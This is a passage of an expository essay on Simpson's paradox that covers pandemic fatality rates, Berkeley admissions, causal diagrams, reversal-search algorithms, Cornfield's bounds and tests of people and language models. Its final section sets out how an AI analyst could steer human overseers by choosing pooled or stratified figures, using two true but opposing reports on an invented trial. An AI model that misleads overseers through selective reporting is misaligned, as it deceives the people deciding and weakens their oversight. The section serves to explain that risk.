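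Differences in testing also distort the comparison, since a large share of cases will be fatal in a country that tests only seriously ill people. On the quarantined cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, there were 3,063 tests for 3,711 people, and about half of the 619 infections detected had caused no symptoms. Only 1.1% of these cases were fatal, even though the passengers were old. Testing depends on both the country and the patient's age, and grouping cases by age does not correct for differences in testing.

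The direct and indirect effects had opposite signs in 64 of 132 comparisons among eleven countries and the cruise ship, with each pair compared in both directions. South Africa, Colombia and Argentina had low pooled rates largely because their patients were young, so a ranking by pooled rates would have made their handling of the disease look better than it was.

### Whom each figure holds responsible

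A health minister might reasonably object to being blamed for the age of the population. The median age was 45.4 in Italy and 38.4 in China, and no policy adopted in 2020 could have changed that. But the ages of confirmed cases also depended on who caught the virus and who was tested. People aged 80 or over made up 7.5% of Italy's population but 19% of its confirmed cases.

A rough calculation separates the two. If the patients in each country had had the same age distribution as its general population, China's death rates at each age would have produced a fatality rate of 2.7% in Italy and 1.4% in China. That difference of 1.3 points is about 40% of the 3.3-point indirect effect. The rest arose because older Italians were heavily overrepresented among confirmed cases. Testing and contact between generations may explain much of this overrepresentation, and some may reflect a failure to protect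 older people from infection. If so, standardising by age removes the effect of that failure from the comparison and leaves a figure that mainly reflects what happened to people after they fell ill.

The Berkeley figures can be used to assign responsibility in a similar way. The departmental rates reflect the admissions committees' decisions, and they largely clear the committees if applicants were equally qualified. The pooled rates also reflect the influence of schools, families and employers, and the university's decisions about how to divide its money between subjects. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the case ended without a finding of wrongdoing because people did not regard the effect of gender through department choice as unfair. This moral judgement did as much to clear the university as the statistics did.

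Stratified figures can also suggest discrimination when the pooled figure does not. *Evidence for Police Discrimination* gives a hypothetical example in which police in Pittsburgh stop members of a minority at the same rate as everyone else across the city, but at a higher rate within every district. A police chief would then prefer the citywide figure, just as a dean at Berkeley would prefer the departmental figures.

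Bickel and colleagues warned that federal agencies relying on the pooled figures would have felt justified in withholding substantial research funds from Berkeley. That money helped support graduate students, so withholding it would have hurt women too, including those who had entered the physical and biological sciences when few other women did.

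## Whether the data can show which level is right

Every choice between pooled and stratified figures so far has depended on knowledge from outside the table, such as whether a drug could have changed a patient's blood pressure. An *overseer*, someone who has to decide from figures an analyst has prepared, may lack that knowledge. The overseer's choice would be much easier if the data showed which level was right, or if reversals were so rare that finding one suggested a problem.

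### Three processes behind one table

Pearl's table of 80 patients supports opposite conclusions about the drug, depending on what the rows represent. If they are men and women, the third variable is a confounder and the drug does harm, but if they are levels of blood pressure, the third variable is a mediator and the drug helps.

The same counts can also arise when the third variable is a collider. For example, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, and 50% of the patients on it recover, compared with 40% of the others. Researchers then send everyone a questionnaire. Among patients on the drug, the response rate is 90% for those who recovered and 60% for those who did not. Among the others, the rates are 44% and 12.5%. On average, the patients who reply have the same counts as the men in Pearl's table, and the rest have the same counts as the women. The drug helps here too, although patients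 on it recover less often than the others in both groups.

Any table can come from all three kinds of process, because the probability of a combination of treatment $x$, outcome $y$ and third variable $z$ can be broken down in several ways:

$$P(x,y,z) = P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid x,z) = P(x)\,P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,z) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,P(z \mid x,y)$$

The three products correspond to diagrams in which the third variable is a confounder, a mediator and a collider, respectively. Pearl calls diagrams *observationally equivalent* if each can produce every set of data that the others can. A study of a million patients would estimate the same probabilities more precisely, but its data would still fit all three diagrams.

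Data can rule out a diagram that lacks an arrow. If sex had no connection with who took the drug, finding 30 men among the 40 patients who took it and 10 among the 40 who did not would be extremely unlikely. A randomized experiment could narrow the choice further, because patients given Pearl's drug would do worse overall than the others if the third variable was a confounder, and better if it was a mediator or a collider. The experiment would not distinguish a mediator from a collider, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug would not need to know which it was.

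Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, propose a way to choose without knowing the whole diagram. They assume that a hidden common cause fully explains why the third variable is associated with the treatment and the outcome. If this cause and the other variables each have two values, they prove that comparing patients with the same value of the hidden cause gives the same direction as the stratified figures. An analyst could then use the stratified figures without observing the cause. If the hidden cause has three or more values, either direction is possible.

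No table of this kind could be evidence against Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan's assumption of a hidden cause, because the third variable can itself serve, arithmetically, as that cause. The assumption also fits the numbers in Simpson's playing-card example, where the stratified figures are misleading. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan themselves say that the pooled figures are right when the treatment influences the third variable, so an analyst still has to know whether it does.

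They also question the example of the white and black plants, because a plant's genes may determine both its colour and its height. The objection is biologically sensible, but it should not change the grower's decision. A grower who buys white seed gets the genes that come with it, and so should still expect the pooled yield.

### Five variables and five reversals

Adjusting for more variables does not necessarily bring an analyst closer to the truth. Pearl describes a simulation with a treatment $X$, an outcome $Y$ and five other variables, in which dividing the data by each further variable can reverse the result. An analyst can tell which results to trust by using the back-door criterion, which requires blocking every non-causal path.

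| Cases divided by | Open back-door path | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $X \leftarrow Z_1 \rightarrow Z_3 \rightarrow Y$ | No |
| $Z_1$ | None | Yes |
| $Z_1, Z_2$ | $X \leftarrow$ hidden variable $\rightarrow Z_2 \leftarrow Z_3 \rightarrow Y$ | No |
| $Z_1, Z_2, Z_3$ | None | Yes |
| $Z_1$ to $Z_4$ | Another path, opened by $Z_4$ | No |
| $Z_1$ to $Z_5$ | None | Yes |

Stratifying by $Z_1$ alone gives the right answer because $Z_1$ is a confounder: it influences the treatment directly and the outcome through $Z_3$. $Z_2$ is a collider, so stratifying by it as well creates an association between the hidden variable and $Z_3$, which biases the comparison again. Adding $Z_3$ to the stratification removes that bias, and the last two variables repeat the pattern.

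Even if the treatment really helps, the simulation's numbers can make it look harmful in the pooled figures, helpful after division by one variable, harmful after division by two, and so on. An analyst who stopped after two variables and another who stopped after three would reach opposite conclusions, and their results would not show which of them was right. In Pearl's imaginary example, students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades than nonsmokers of the same age, and higher grades than nonsmokers of the same age and parental income.

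Readers can try this with DAGitty's *An Illustration of Pearl's Simpson Machine*, a web page that generates simulations of different sizes and shows how the estimated effect changes with each adjustment.

Dai and Wang (2025), in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, prove that a series of reversals can be any length. In their worked example, option A succeeds in 80% of cases and option B in 60%. They then divide the cases three times, each time into two.

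| Divisions | A's success rate against B's in each stratum |
|---|---|
| None | 80% v 60% |
| One | 20% v 35%, 89% v 94% |
| Two | 11% v 6%, 78% v 63%, 47% v 27%, 98% v 97% |
| Three | 1.5% v 3.0%, 53% v 73%, 21% v 36%, 88% v 94%, 8% v 15%, 69% v 83%, 29% v 49%, 99.2% v 99.6% |

A leads in every stratum after two divisions and trails in every stratum after one or three. Dai and Wang conclude that big data may not guarantee correct inferences. However, their strata have no causal basis, so the example shows that repeated reversals are possible but not that real variables often produce them. The example also requires A's and B's cases to be distributed very differently across the strata. The first division puts 13% of A's cases but 58% of B's in the same stratum.

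### Making a reversal to order

Dai and Wang's proof also shows that there is always a division that reverses a pooled comparison, as long as both groups have successes and failures and enough cases to divide. Suppose treatment A succeeds in 60 of 100 patients and treatment B in 50 of 100. An analyst who wants B to look better can divide the patients like this.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
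| Part 1 | 55/60 = 91.7% | 19/20 = 95.0% |
| Part 2 | 5/40 = 12.5% | 31/80 = 38.8% |
| All patients | 60/100 = 60% | 50/100 = 50% |

A drawing helps show why this is possible. Each group is drawn as an arrow, with failures measured across and successes measured up, so a steeper arrow means a higher success rate. A's arrow goes 40 across and 60 up, and B's goes 50 across and 50 up. Dividing a group replaces its arrow with two shorter ones, laid end to end, that finish in the same place. Both of B's shorter arrows can be steeper than A's corresponding ones, even though A's original arrow is steeper than B's.

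There are 61 × 41 × 51 × 51, or about 6.5 million, ways to divide these successes and failures between two parts. Hadjicostas (1998), in *The Asymptotic Proportion of Subdivisions of a 2×2 Table*, proved that for large tables at most one in twelve such divisions produces a reversal. Even if the proportion were far smaller, an analyst could choose from thousands of divisions that produce one.

The analyst still has to say what the parts are. Part 1 contains 74 of the 110 successes but only 6 of the 90 failures, because the example sorts patients largely by how their treatment turned out. It would have to be labelled "mostly patients who got better", and nobody would accept that as a fair basis for comparing treatments. A division is convincing only if it matches a recorded variable and there is good reason to think that variable matters. Preferably, the variable was recorded before the outcomes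 were known. A second analyst could use the recorded variable to sort the same patients into the same parts.

This constraint weakens as the number of recorded variables grows. There are many ways to divide even a single variable. An analyst who divides patients by age could defend a boundary at 40, 50 or 65.

### How often reversals arise

The more common reversals are, the fewer recorded variables an analyst would have to try to find one. Linusson and Stamps (2018), in *Correlation and Simpson Conversion in 2×2×2 Contingency Tables*, describe a result that Pavlides and Perlman published in 2009, with a proof by Hadjicostas. A table with two options, two outcomes and two strata has eight cells. If every way of dividing the cases among those cells is equally likely, the probability of a reversal is exactly 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. The same option does better in both strata in half of these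 tables, so pooling reverses the result in 1 in 30 of that half.

The figure depends on the distribution from which the random tables are drawn. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, reversals occur in 2.67% of tables. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan prefer a distribution that does not depend on whether cells are split or merged beforehand. Under that distribution, a few cells tend to hold most of the cases, and reversals occur in 4.29% of tables.

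These percentages are low enough to suggest that someone who sees a reversal has found something unusual. But they apply to a single division that nobody picked for its result. If an analyst tries 40 variables and each independently has a 1 in 60 chance of producing a reversal, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - \left(\frac{59}{60}\right)^{40} \approx 0.49$$

With the 4.29% figure, it is 83%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also doubts whether such estimates mean much for real data, which researchers can divide in many ways.

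Treating the 40 divisions as independent is an idealisation. Many variables overlap, as income and education do, and dividing by either may give much the same result. The divisions also share the same pooled comparison, so many of them may reverse it if the pooled difference is tiny, and perhaps none will if it is huge. The 49% is therefore only a rough guide, but it shows why a reversal that someone went looking for is weak evidence that the pooled figure is misleading. An overseer who sees one reversed table cannot tell how many other variables the analyst tried.

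### Searching for every reversal

Computers can now search a dataset for reversals systematically. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox in Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Irish loan applications. Lenders approved a higher share of loans for moving than of loans for houses overall, but not in any single region.

| Region | Moving loans approved | House loans approved |
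|---|---|---|
| Leinster | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Ulster | 25.00% | 50.00% |
| Northern Ireland | 14.29% | 22.67% |
| Connacht | 0.00% | 5.26% |
| Munster | 0.00% | 20.00% |
| Overall | 22.22% | 20.00% |

Because of the tie in Leinster, this is not a strict reversal, but Yang and colleagues allow ties in some strata. Chance may also have played a large part. The percentages for moving loans are consistent with as few as 18 applications and 4 approvals. If there were only 18 applications, one fewer approval would have lowered the overall rate for moving loans to 16.7%, below the rate for house loans.

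The 2025 version of *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* reports the results of running a program on four datasets. The program lists the subgroups defined by fixing the values of one or more columns, such as applicants who own their homes. Within each subgroup, it compares two values of another column, such as two loan purposes, then divides the cases by a further column and checks whether the comparison reverses.

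| Dataset | Records | Columns for grouping | Reversals | Share redundant | Distinct reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 48,842 | 8 | 3,880 | 20.3% | 3,460 |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 22 | 6,878 | 47.8% | 4,931 |
| Irish loans | about 3 million | 12 | 18,330 | 21.7% | 16,293 |
| Diabetes | 253,681 | 35 | 1,464,250 | 44.7% | 1,065,189 |

A reversal is redundant if another reversal describes the same pattern. This can happen because two descriptions pick out the same records, because two columns divide the records in the same way, as a region's name and its code would, or because two outcomes rise and fall together. The program treats each set of duplicates as one reversal.

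Recognising duplicates also made the program 6.72 times as fast, on average, as one that checked every combination separately. Ignoring subgroups with less than 0.1% of the records halved the remaining time. But the number of possible subgroups grows exponentially with the number of columns. Yang and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, and nobody knows a generally fast way to do that.

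To test whether the reversals were due to chance, they randomly changed the outcomes of 5% of the records involved and repeated this 10,000 times for each reversal. Reversals based on larger subgroups were more likely to survive. This test gives some protection against reading too much into a few cases, but it doesn't show which level is right, because a reversal can be stable whether the third variable is a confounder, a mediator or a collider.

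Yang and colleagues argue for finding all the reversals because analysts who explore a dataset don't know in advance which divisions will expose one. The results also show that a single reversal is a weak warning. The diabetes data contain more than a million distinct reversals, which would take about two years to read through at one a minute without a break. To know which figure to use, an analyst would need a causal explanation for each.

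### How strong a third variable must be

Schield (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, argues that a third variable can reverse a comparison only if it is strong enough, and that people can calculate how strong it must be. He is answering a student who concluded that no observational study is worth trusting. The same answer applies to an overseer who might distrust every pooled figure because some division can reverse almost any comparison.

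The idea comes from the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some people's genes might make them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. He pointed out that 51% of fraternal twin pairs differed in their smoking habits, compared with 24% of identical pairs, who are genetically more alike. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 by working out what such a gene would have to be like.

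Suppose that smoking does nothing and that the risk of cancer is $e_1$ with the gene and $e_0$ without it. If a share $s$ of smokers and a smaller share $n$ of non-smokers have the gene, the ratio of their cancer rates is

$$\frac{e_0 + (e_1 - e_0)\,s}{e_0 + (e_1 - e_0)\,n} \le \frac{s}{n}$$

The ratio cannot exceed $s/n$ because the same $e_0$ in the numerator and denominator pulls it towards 1. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need it. If 12% of non-smokers had it, the explanation would be impossible, because more than 100% of smokers would need it. Fisher's twin data suggested that genes influence smoking, but not that any gene was distributed so unevenly between smokers and non-smokers. According to Schield, Fisher never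 replied.

There is a similar condition for differences between rates. Cornfield and colleagues thought that it led to no useful conclusion, but Schield recommends it to students because it is simple. If option A has no effect of its own on outcome $E$, and a two-valued third variable $C$ accounts for the whole pooled difference, then

$$P(E \mid A) - P(E \mid \lnot A) = \big[P(E \mid C) - P(E \mid \lnot C)\big]\,\big[P(C \mid A) - P(C \mid \lnot A)\big]$$

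A third variable can cancel a pooled difference of 40 points only if the difference in outcome between its strata, multiplied by the difference between the two groups' mixes, reaches 40 points. Neither difference can exceed 100 points, so each must be at least as large as the pooled difference. If the mixes differ by 50 points, for example, the outcomes must differ by at least 80.

Schield's hospital example gives a practical bound. The death rate is 3% at a city hospital and 2% at a rural one. Across both hospitals, 3.8% of patients in poor condition die, compared with 1.2% of those in good condition. The gap between the two kinds of patient is 2.6 points, so for their condition to explain the whole 1-point difference between the hospitals, the share of patients in poor condition must differ by

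$$\frac{1.0}{2.6} \approx 38 \text{ percentage points}$$

This is 69% of the city hospital's patients and 31% of the rural hospital's. The difference in mix would have to be even larger for the city hospital to be safer for both kinds of patient. If the hospitals' records showed shares of 55% and 45%, patients' condition could not have reversed the comparison.

Some real variables are easily strong enough to reverse a comparison. Linusson and Stamps give the example of the US House vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which 80% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats supported. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support it in both the North (95% to 85%) and the South (9% to 0%). Splitting the vote by region reverses the Republicans' 17-point lead because support was 86 points higher among Northern Democrats than Southern ones, and Southerners made up 37% of the Democrats but only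 6% of the Republicans.

The bound is less reassuring when the pooled difference is small. A variable that changes the outcome by 20 points can cancel a 2-point lead if its prevalence differs by only 10 points between the groups, and many ordinary characteristics differ by that much. Several weak variables may also together cancel a lead that none of them could cancel alone. The bound also does not show which level is right, since a mediator can be as strong as a confounder.

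Its main advantage is that it also applies to variables nobody recorded, which no search of the data can find. An overseer who sees only the hospitals' overall death rates and suspects that the city hospital takes sicker patients can use it without case-level data. With a doctor's rough estimate of how much more often sicker patients die, the overseer can calculate how different the two hospitals' patients would have to be, and people who know the hospitals can judge whether that difference is believable.

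## Whether people and language models notice a reversal

The calculation about the two hospitals is useful only to an overseer who suspects that their patients differ. If people who saw a pooled figure always asked for the stratified ones, and vice versa, it would matter little which an analyst reported. Since at least the early 1990s, psychologists have tested how people handle data that contain a reversal. Their experiments mostly gave participants the information for both kinds of figure, so the task was easier than that of an overseer who receives one figure and has to think to ask for another.

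### Students who followed the causal story

In *Causal Paradox* (1995), Waldmann and Hagmayer asked 36 students at the University of Tübingen whether irradiating tropical fruit improved its quality. Each student studied a two-page list of 80 samples that showed whether each was irradiated and whether its quality was good. The table gives the share of good samples.

| | Page A | Page B | Both pages |
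|---|---|---|---|
| Irradiated | 16/36 = 44% | 0/4 = 0% | 16/40 = 40% |
| Not irradiated | 3/4 = 75% | 5/36 = 14% | 8/40 = 20% |

Overall, irradiated fruit was good twice as often as fruit that had not been irradiated, but on each page it was good less often. Some students learned that the pages listed two types of fruit, which irradiation would probably affect differently. Others learned that the pages came from two investigators, who had received their samples at random. A control group heard nothing about the pages. The students rated the effect of irradiation on a scale from −10 (a strong deterioration) to +10 (a strong improvement).

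The average rating was −4.33 among students who thought the pages showed two types of fruit, +5.17 among those who thought the pages came from two investigators, and +4.75 in the control group. Half of the students saw the opposite pattern, so the signs of their ratings were reversed before averaging. The students used the stratified figures when they had a reason to think the strata mattered, and the pooled figures otherwise.

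They also seem to have taken the explanation on trust, since the ratings in this group were statistically indistinguishable from those in the control group. If chance had decided which investigator got which samples, the probability of one of them getting 36 of the 40 irradiated samples would be less than one in a trillion. A suspicious student might have wondered whether the investigators received similar fruit, or whether one graded more harshly.

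A second experiment, with 48 students, applied the same numbers to a new way of watering two kinds of desert plant. Some students read a hint that the new method might affect the two kinds differently. Some got a list with each kind on its own page, and others got one that mixed the kinds.

| Average rating | Hint | No hint |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind on its own page | −2.33 | −2.58 |
| Both kinds mixed together | −3.75 | +0.83 |

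Every list named the kind of plant, so all the students could have worked out the stratified figures. Either separate pages or a hint was enough to make them do so. Students who had neither gave the watering method a slightly positive average rating, even though it did worse for both kinds of plant.

People likely miss some reversals because noticing them takes effort. In *'Intuitive Analysis of Covariance' and Group Stereotype Formation*, Schaller and O'Brien (1992) showed people how well two groups solved anagrams. One group did better overall, but the other had mostly attempted longer anagrams and did better once length was taken into account. According to a summary in Waldmann and Hagmayer's *Estimating causal strength* (2001), participants ignored length unless the experimenters told them to organise the data by it or gave them more time. The summary also covers earlier experiments in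 which people judged whether coloured liquids helped plants to grow, and mostly did compare like with like. Waldmann and Hagmayer's own first experiment appears to be the 1995 fruit study, not an independent replication of it. They add two further experiments and conclude that both causal assumptions and effort affect how people read such data.

### Readers who missed the reversal or chose the wrong level

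In *Inductive Reasoning and Judgment Interference*, Fiedler, Walther and colleagues (2003) reported less encouraging results from eight experiments. They used data in which women did worse than men overall but better than men at each of two universities. In the first five experiments, participants tended to assume that women also did worse at each university, even when they were highly motivated and had been prompted to think about the problem in a suitable way. They expected a pattern in the whole to hold in the parts, which is the opposite of the mistake that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues illustrated with their marbles.

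Participants in the other three experiments managed the task. In those experiments, the researchers made the university more prominent and gender less prominent, and added cues about the order of events that clarified the university's causal role. This suggests that people can understand a reversal if the presentation directs them to the third variable, but a report that gives only pooled figures draws attention away from it.

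Training can help too. In *Training in Statistical Reasoning Inhibits the Formation of Erroneous Group Stereotypes*, Schaller and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned 60 students to a control group or to one of two kinds of training in the logic of analysis of covariance, a method of comparing groups while allowing for another variable. About a week later, the students formed impressions of groups from misleading data. The trained students were more accurate than the untrained ones, who formed mistaken stereotypes. A second study, of 82 people, replicated the result, and a third, of 44, tested another possible explanation for it. These studies don't show whether the benefit would last through months of ordinary work.

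All these studies tested the ability to notice the third variable and allow for it when it mattered. An overseer may also be given two sets of figures and have to choose between them. Ermark, Kutzner and Fiedler (2020), in *A Collective Approach to Inductive Inference & Causal Reasoning Using Simpson's Paradox*, tested this with two contradictory articles about two fictitious drugs meant to prevent heart attacks by regulating blood pressure. One article gave pooled figures. The other divided patients either by blood pressure, which the drugs affected, or by family predisposition, which no drug can change. The better drug was the one favoured by the pooled figures in the blood-pressure version and by the stratified figures in the family-predisposition version. Participants received an explanation of the causes and had to choose a drug.

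The 99 people who worked alone did no better than chance. Groups of three did better, and the reported statistics imply that about 22 of the 31 groups chose correctly. Across individuals and groups, the odds of a correct choice were about 2.6 times as high when the pooled figures were right.

If the individuals were right half of the time overall, that ratio would mean about 62% correct choices in the blood-pressure version and 38% in the other. The percentages would be the same if 62% of readers preferred the drug with the better pooled figures, whichever explanation they had read, so the results are consistent with individuals not using the causal story. Ermark and colleagues suggest that people did better with the pooled figures because these take less effort to use.

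In a follow-up with 93 people, the members of each group of three chose individually before discussing the problem. The groups' joint decisions were not significantly better than a majority vote of those first choices or the choice of the most confident member. An organisation might get much of the benefit of a committee by asking several people separately, although this was a small study reported on a conference poster.

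Readers who want one conclusion to be true might accept a pooled figure that supports it without question, but look hard for a third variable when the figure contradicts it. Most of these experiments cannot show whether this happens. Waldmann and Hagmayer's students, for example, had no reason to hope that irradiation improved fruit. Schaller and colleagues' second study considered motivation, but its evidence was preliminary.

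### The Israeli vaccine figures

People also meet such data outside the laboratory. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* lists examples from research on memory, educational testing and drugs for dementia, and suggests that reversals are not rare. A much more public example of misleading pooled figures came from Israel in August 2021, when about 60% of the people with severe COVID-19 were vaccinated. Jeffrey Morris, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, noted that opponents of vaccination and supporters of a third dose both emphasised this figure.

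The percentage means little without knowing how many people were vaccinated. The usual measure of a vaccine's effectiveness compares rates instead:

$$\text{effectiveness} = 1 - \frac{\text{rate of severe illness among the vaccinated}}{\text{rate of severe illness among the unvaccinated}}$$

Severe illness was 3.1 times as common among unvaccinated Israelis as among the fully vaccinated, which gives an effectiveness of about 67%. This pooled figure understated the vaccine's effectiveness because age was a confounder. Lead Stories' *Fact check: Israel stats do not show COVID vaccine are ineffective* (2021) reports from Morris's analysis that 90% of older people were vaccinated, compared with 73% of those under 50. Older people were also far more likely to become severely ill. Within each age group, Morris put the vaccine's effectiveness at 85% or more.

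A simplified example shows how age can account for such a gap. Suppose that two thirds of the population is under 50, that severe illness is 20 times as common among unvaccinated older people as among unvaccinated younger ones, and that the vaccine prevents 85% of severe cases in both age groups. With the Israeli vaccination rates, older people make up 38% of the vaccinated but only 16% of the unvaccinated. If the risk to an unvaccinated younger person is 1, the average risks are

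- Unvaccinated: 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 20 = 4.0
- Vaccinated: 0.15 × (0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 20) = 1.2

Using unrounded figures, the pooled effectiveness is 69%, even though the vaccine is 85% effective for everyone.

Pooling weakened the vaccine's apparent benefit but did not reverse it, since vaccinated people still had the lower rate overall. Morris called this Simpson's paradox. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay use the term only when pooling reverses or removes an association, though they mention that other writers extend it to cases like this one.

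The figures for deaths were even more misleading. Morris (2021), in *What do new Israeli data say about effect of vaccines & boosters*, examined deaths and critical cases between 10 August and 8 September. With all ages pooled, the vaccines appeared to give no protection against death. Splitting people at age 60 was not enough, because the younger group included children, who rarely died and were mostly unvaccinated, so Morris had to remove them as well. A reader who asked for the figures by age and received two age groups could easily have thought the problem was solved.

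Morris's explanation reached a wide audience. The MAA's *How do we help people understand statistics that matter to them* recommended his post of 17 August, and the University of Pennsylvania (2021) noted that *The New Yorker* and other publications covered his findings. Yet Lead Stories was still correcting the misreading in November, more than two months after the correct explanation became public. These reports don't show how many readers were misled.

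### Tests of language models

A language model may recognise Simpson's paradox in a famous example such as the Berkeley admissions data but miss a reversal in a table that isn't labelled as an example of the paradox. A model that finds the reversal may still use the pooled figures when the stratified ones are appropriate, or vice versa.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested ten models on CausalPitfalls, a set of 75 questions about common mistakes in causal inference. For Simpson's paradox, they simulated five medical datasets. In one, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. In the easiest question, they named the confounder, told the model to adjust for it and asked whether Simpson's paradox was present. In the hardest, they asked only whether the treatment affected the outcome. For full marks, an answer had to identify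 the confounder, describe the relationship within the subgroups and explain that the pooled figures were misleading.

The table shows scores for five of the models. The confounding scores combine the questions on Simpson's paradox with others on colliders, and the last two columns cover all 15 topics in the benchmark.

| Model | Confounding, without code | Confounding, with code | All topics, most hints, with code | All topics, no hints, with code |
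|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41.4% | 62.0% | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 47.1% | 57.8% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 25.9% | 38.6% | 55.6% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.1% | 37.2% | 46.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.7% | 32.9% | 39.7% | 18.3% |

Writing and running code helped all five models with confounding, but it hurt some weaker models whose code often failed. Mistral-7B's confounding score, for example, fell from 17.3% to 4.7%. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers. Three doctoral students in statistics checked 150 of them, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum mark.

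Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current AI analyst can do. The test's design is still instructive. Scores fell sharply without the hints, much as Waldmann and Hagmayer's students overlooked the kind of plant when they had neither a hint nor separate pages.

Even the hardest question on Simpson's paradox left only one variable to find, though, because each of those datasets had three and the question named two. The diabetes data that Yang and colleagues searched had 35 columns for grouping. But their program shows that finding reversals does not require a language model with insight into the paradox. A model that can write and run code could do a similar search if its user asked for one or the model started one unprompted.

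The benchmark is an even weaker test of whether a model can choose between pooled and stratified figures. In its questions on Simpson's paradox, the third variable is always a confounder, so a model could answer correctly by always preferring the stratified figures. That habit would give wrong answers on the collider questions, but those use different data, so they cannot show whether a model would change its answer if the numbers stayed the same and only the causal story changed.

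Du and colleagues found that a change of wording could affect a model's answer when it should not. They gave three models data on a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". One version of the data showed that the drink was beneficial, and the other showed that it was harmful. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. All three were right in two of the four cases, no better than guessing. Waldmann and Hagmayer's students also reached different conclusions from the same data, but they had been told something relevant about the causes, whereas a brand name has no effect on a drinker's health.

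Models can also report a reversal where there is none. Du and colleagues asked models whether data on research grants in the Netherlands showed a bias in favour of men. Every model they tested answered incorrectly, either by attributing the raw difference to gender or by suggesting Simpson's paradox. According to Du and colleagues, women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines, and no discipline showed a statistically significant bias. Simpson's paradox was reasonable to consider, but the models should have checked which disciplines women had applied to before offering it as an explanation.

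Ermark and colleagues' experiment would make a better test of whether a model can choose the right level. Researchers could give the model the same counts twice, once divided by blood pressure and once by family predisposition, and see whether its recommendation changed. A model that always pooled or always stratified would be right exactly half the time. CausalPitfalls has no such pairs. Its questions are also directly about cause and effect, whereas an AI analyst often receives a vaguer request, such as a request to summarise how a treatment is performing, and has to decide whether to look at another level. The experiments on people do not show how often someone who received that summary would ask for the figures it left out.

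## How an AI analyst could steer overseers by choosing the level

If overseers seldom ask for the figures a summary leaves out, whoever writes the summary decides whether they see pooled or stratified results. An AI analyst may have the data on every case while the overseer reads a single page. The analyst could then influence the overseer's decision by choosing which results to report, without stating anything false.

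### Two true reports on one trial

In this invented example, a company is comparing a new AI system with its current one. Each system has handled 1,000 tasks, and the logs record whether each task was routine or hard and whether the system made a serious error. An AI analyst with access to the logs reports to the manager who will decide whether to switch.

| | New system | Old system |
|---|---|---|
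| Routine tasks | 9/900 = 1.0% | 1/200 = 0.5% |
| Hard tasks | 10/100 = 10.0% | 64/800 = 8.0% |
| All tasks | 19/1,000 = 1.9% | 65/1,000 = 6.5% |

The old system had the lower error rate on both kinds of task, but the new one had by far the lower rate overall. An analyst could make the case for the new system like this:

> Each system completed 1,000 tasks during the trial. The new system made serious errors on 1.9% of them and the old system on 6.5%. The new system's rate was 71% lower, a difference far too large to be due to chance (*z* = 5.2).

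The case for the old system would look just as honest:

> The new system made serious errors more often than the old one on both routine tasks (1.0% against 0.5%) and hard ones (10% against 8%). Its overall error rate was lower because 90% of its tasks were routine, compared with 20% of the old system's.

The new system's pooled error rate is 4.6 points lower because the difference in the mix of strata lowers it by 5.25 points, while the difference within strata raises it by 0.65.

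The second report omits how weak its evidence is. The *z* for the difference is only 0.8 on routine tasks and 0.6 on hard ones, and one more error by the old system would have made the routine rates equal. With ten times as many tasks and the same rates, *z* would be 2.6 and 2.0, so a longer trial could show whether the differences are real. The first report's *z* of 5.2 is correct, but it only shows that the pooled rates differ, which the mix of routine and hard tasks could explain. A manager who insisted on statistical significance would therefore favour the pooled figures, whether or not they were the right ones.

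### What each report takes for granted

Suppose staff sent most of the hard tasks to the old system because they did not yet trust the new one. Difficulty is then a confounder, so the stratified figures are the right ones. If next month brings the same 1,100 routine and 900 hard tasks, the new system would make about 101 serious errors if it handled them all, and the old system about 78. The trial split the tasks between the two systems and had 84 serious errors, so switching entirely to the new system would increase them.

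Suppose instead that staff assigned the tasks at random, and that about 800 of each system's 1,000 tasks were hard when they arrived. The new system asks for missing information and breaks complicated jobs into simple steps before it starts. The logs record difficulty only after this preparation, so 700 of the new system's hard tasks appear as routine. Recorded difficulty is then a mediator, and the pooled figures are right. On 2,000 such tasks, the new system would make about 38 serious errors and the old one about 130.

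The pooled figures would also be right if the new system had merely applied the label "routine" more loosely, much as teachers in the SAT data began grading more leniently.

Each report therefore steers the manager through a causal assumption that it does not state. A manager who switches because of the first report assumes that the two systems received comparable tasks. One who keeps the old system because of the second assumes that the new system did not influence which tasks were logged as hard. The counts fit both assumptions equally well. The staff who assigned the tasks could say which was true, but neither report gives the manager a reason to ask them.

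### The choices open to the analyst

Besides deciding whether to pool or stratify, the AI analyst chooses which third variable to use, where to put the boundaries between strata and, if it standardises the rates, which reference mix to apply.

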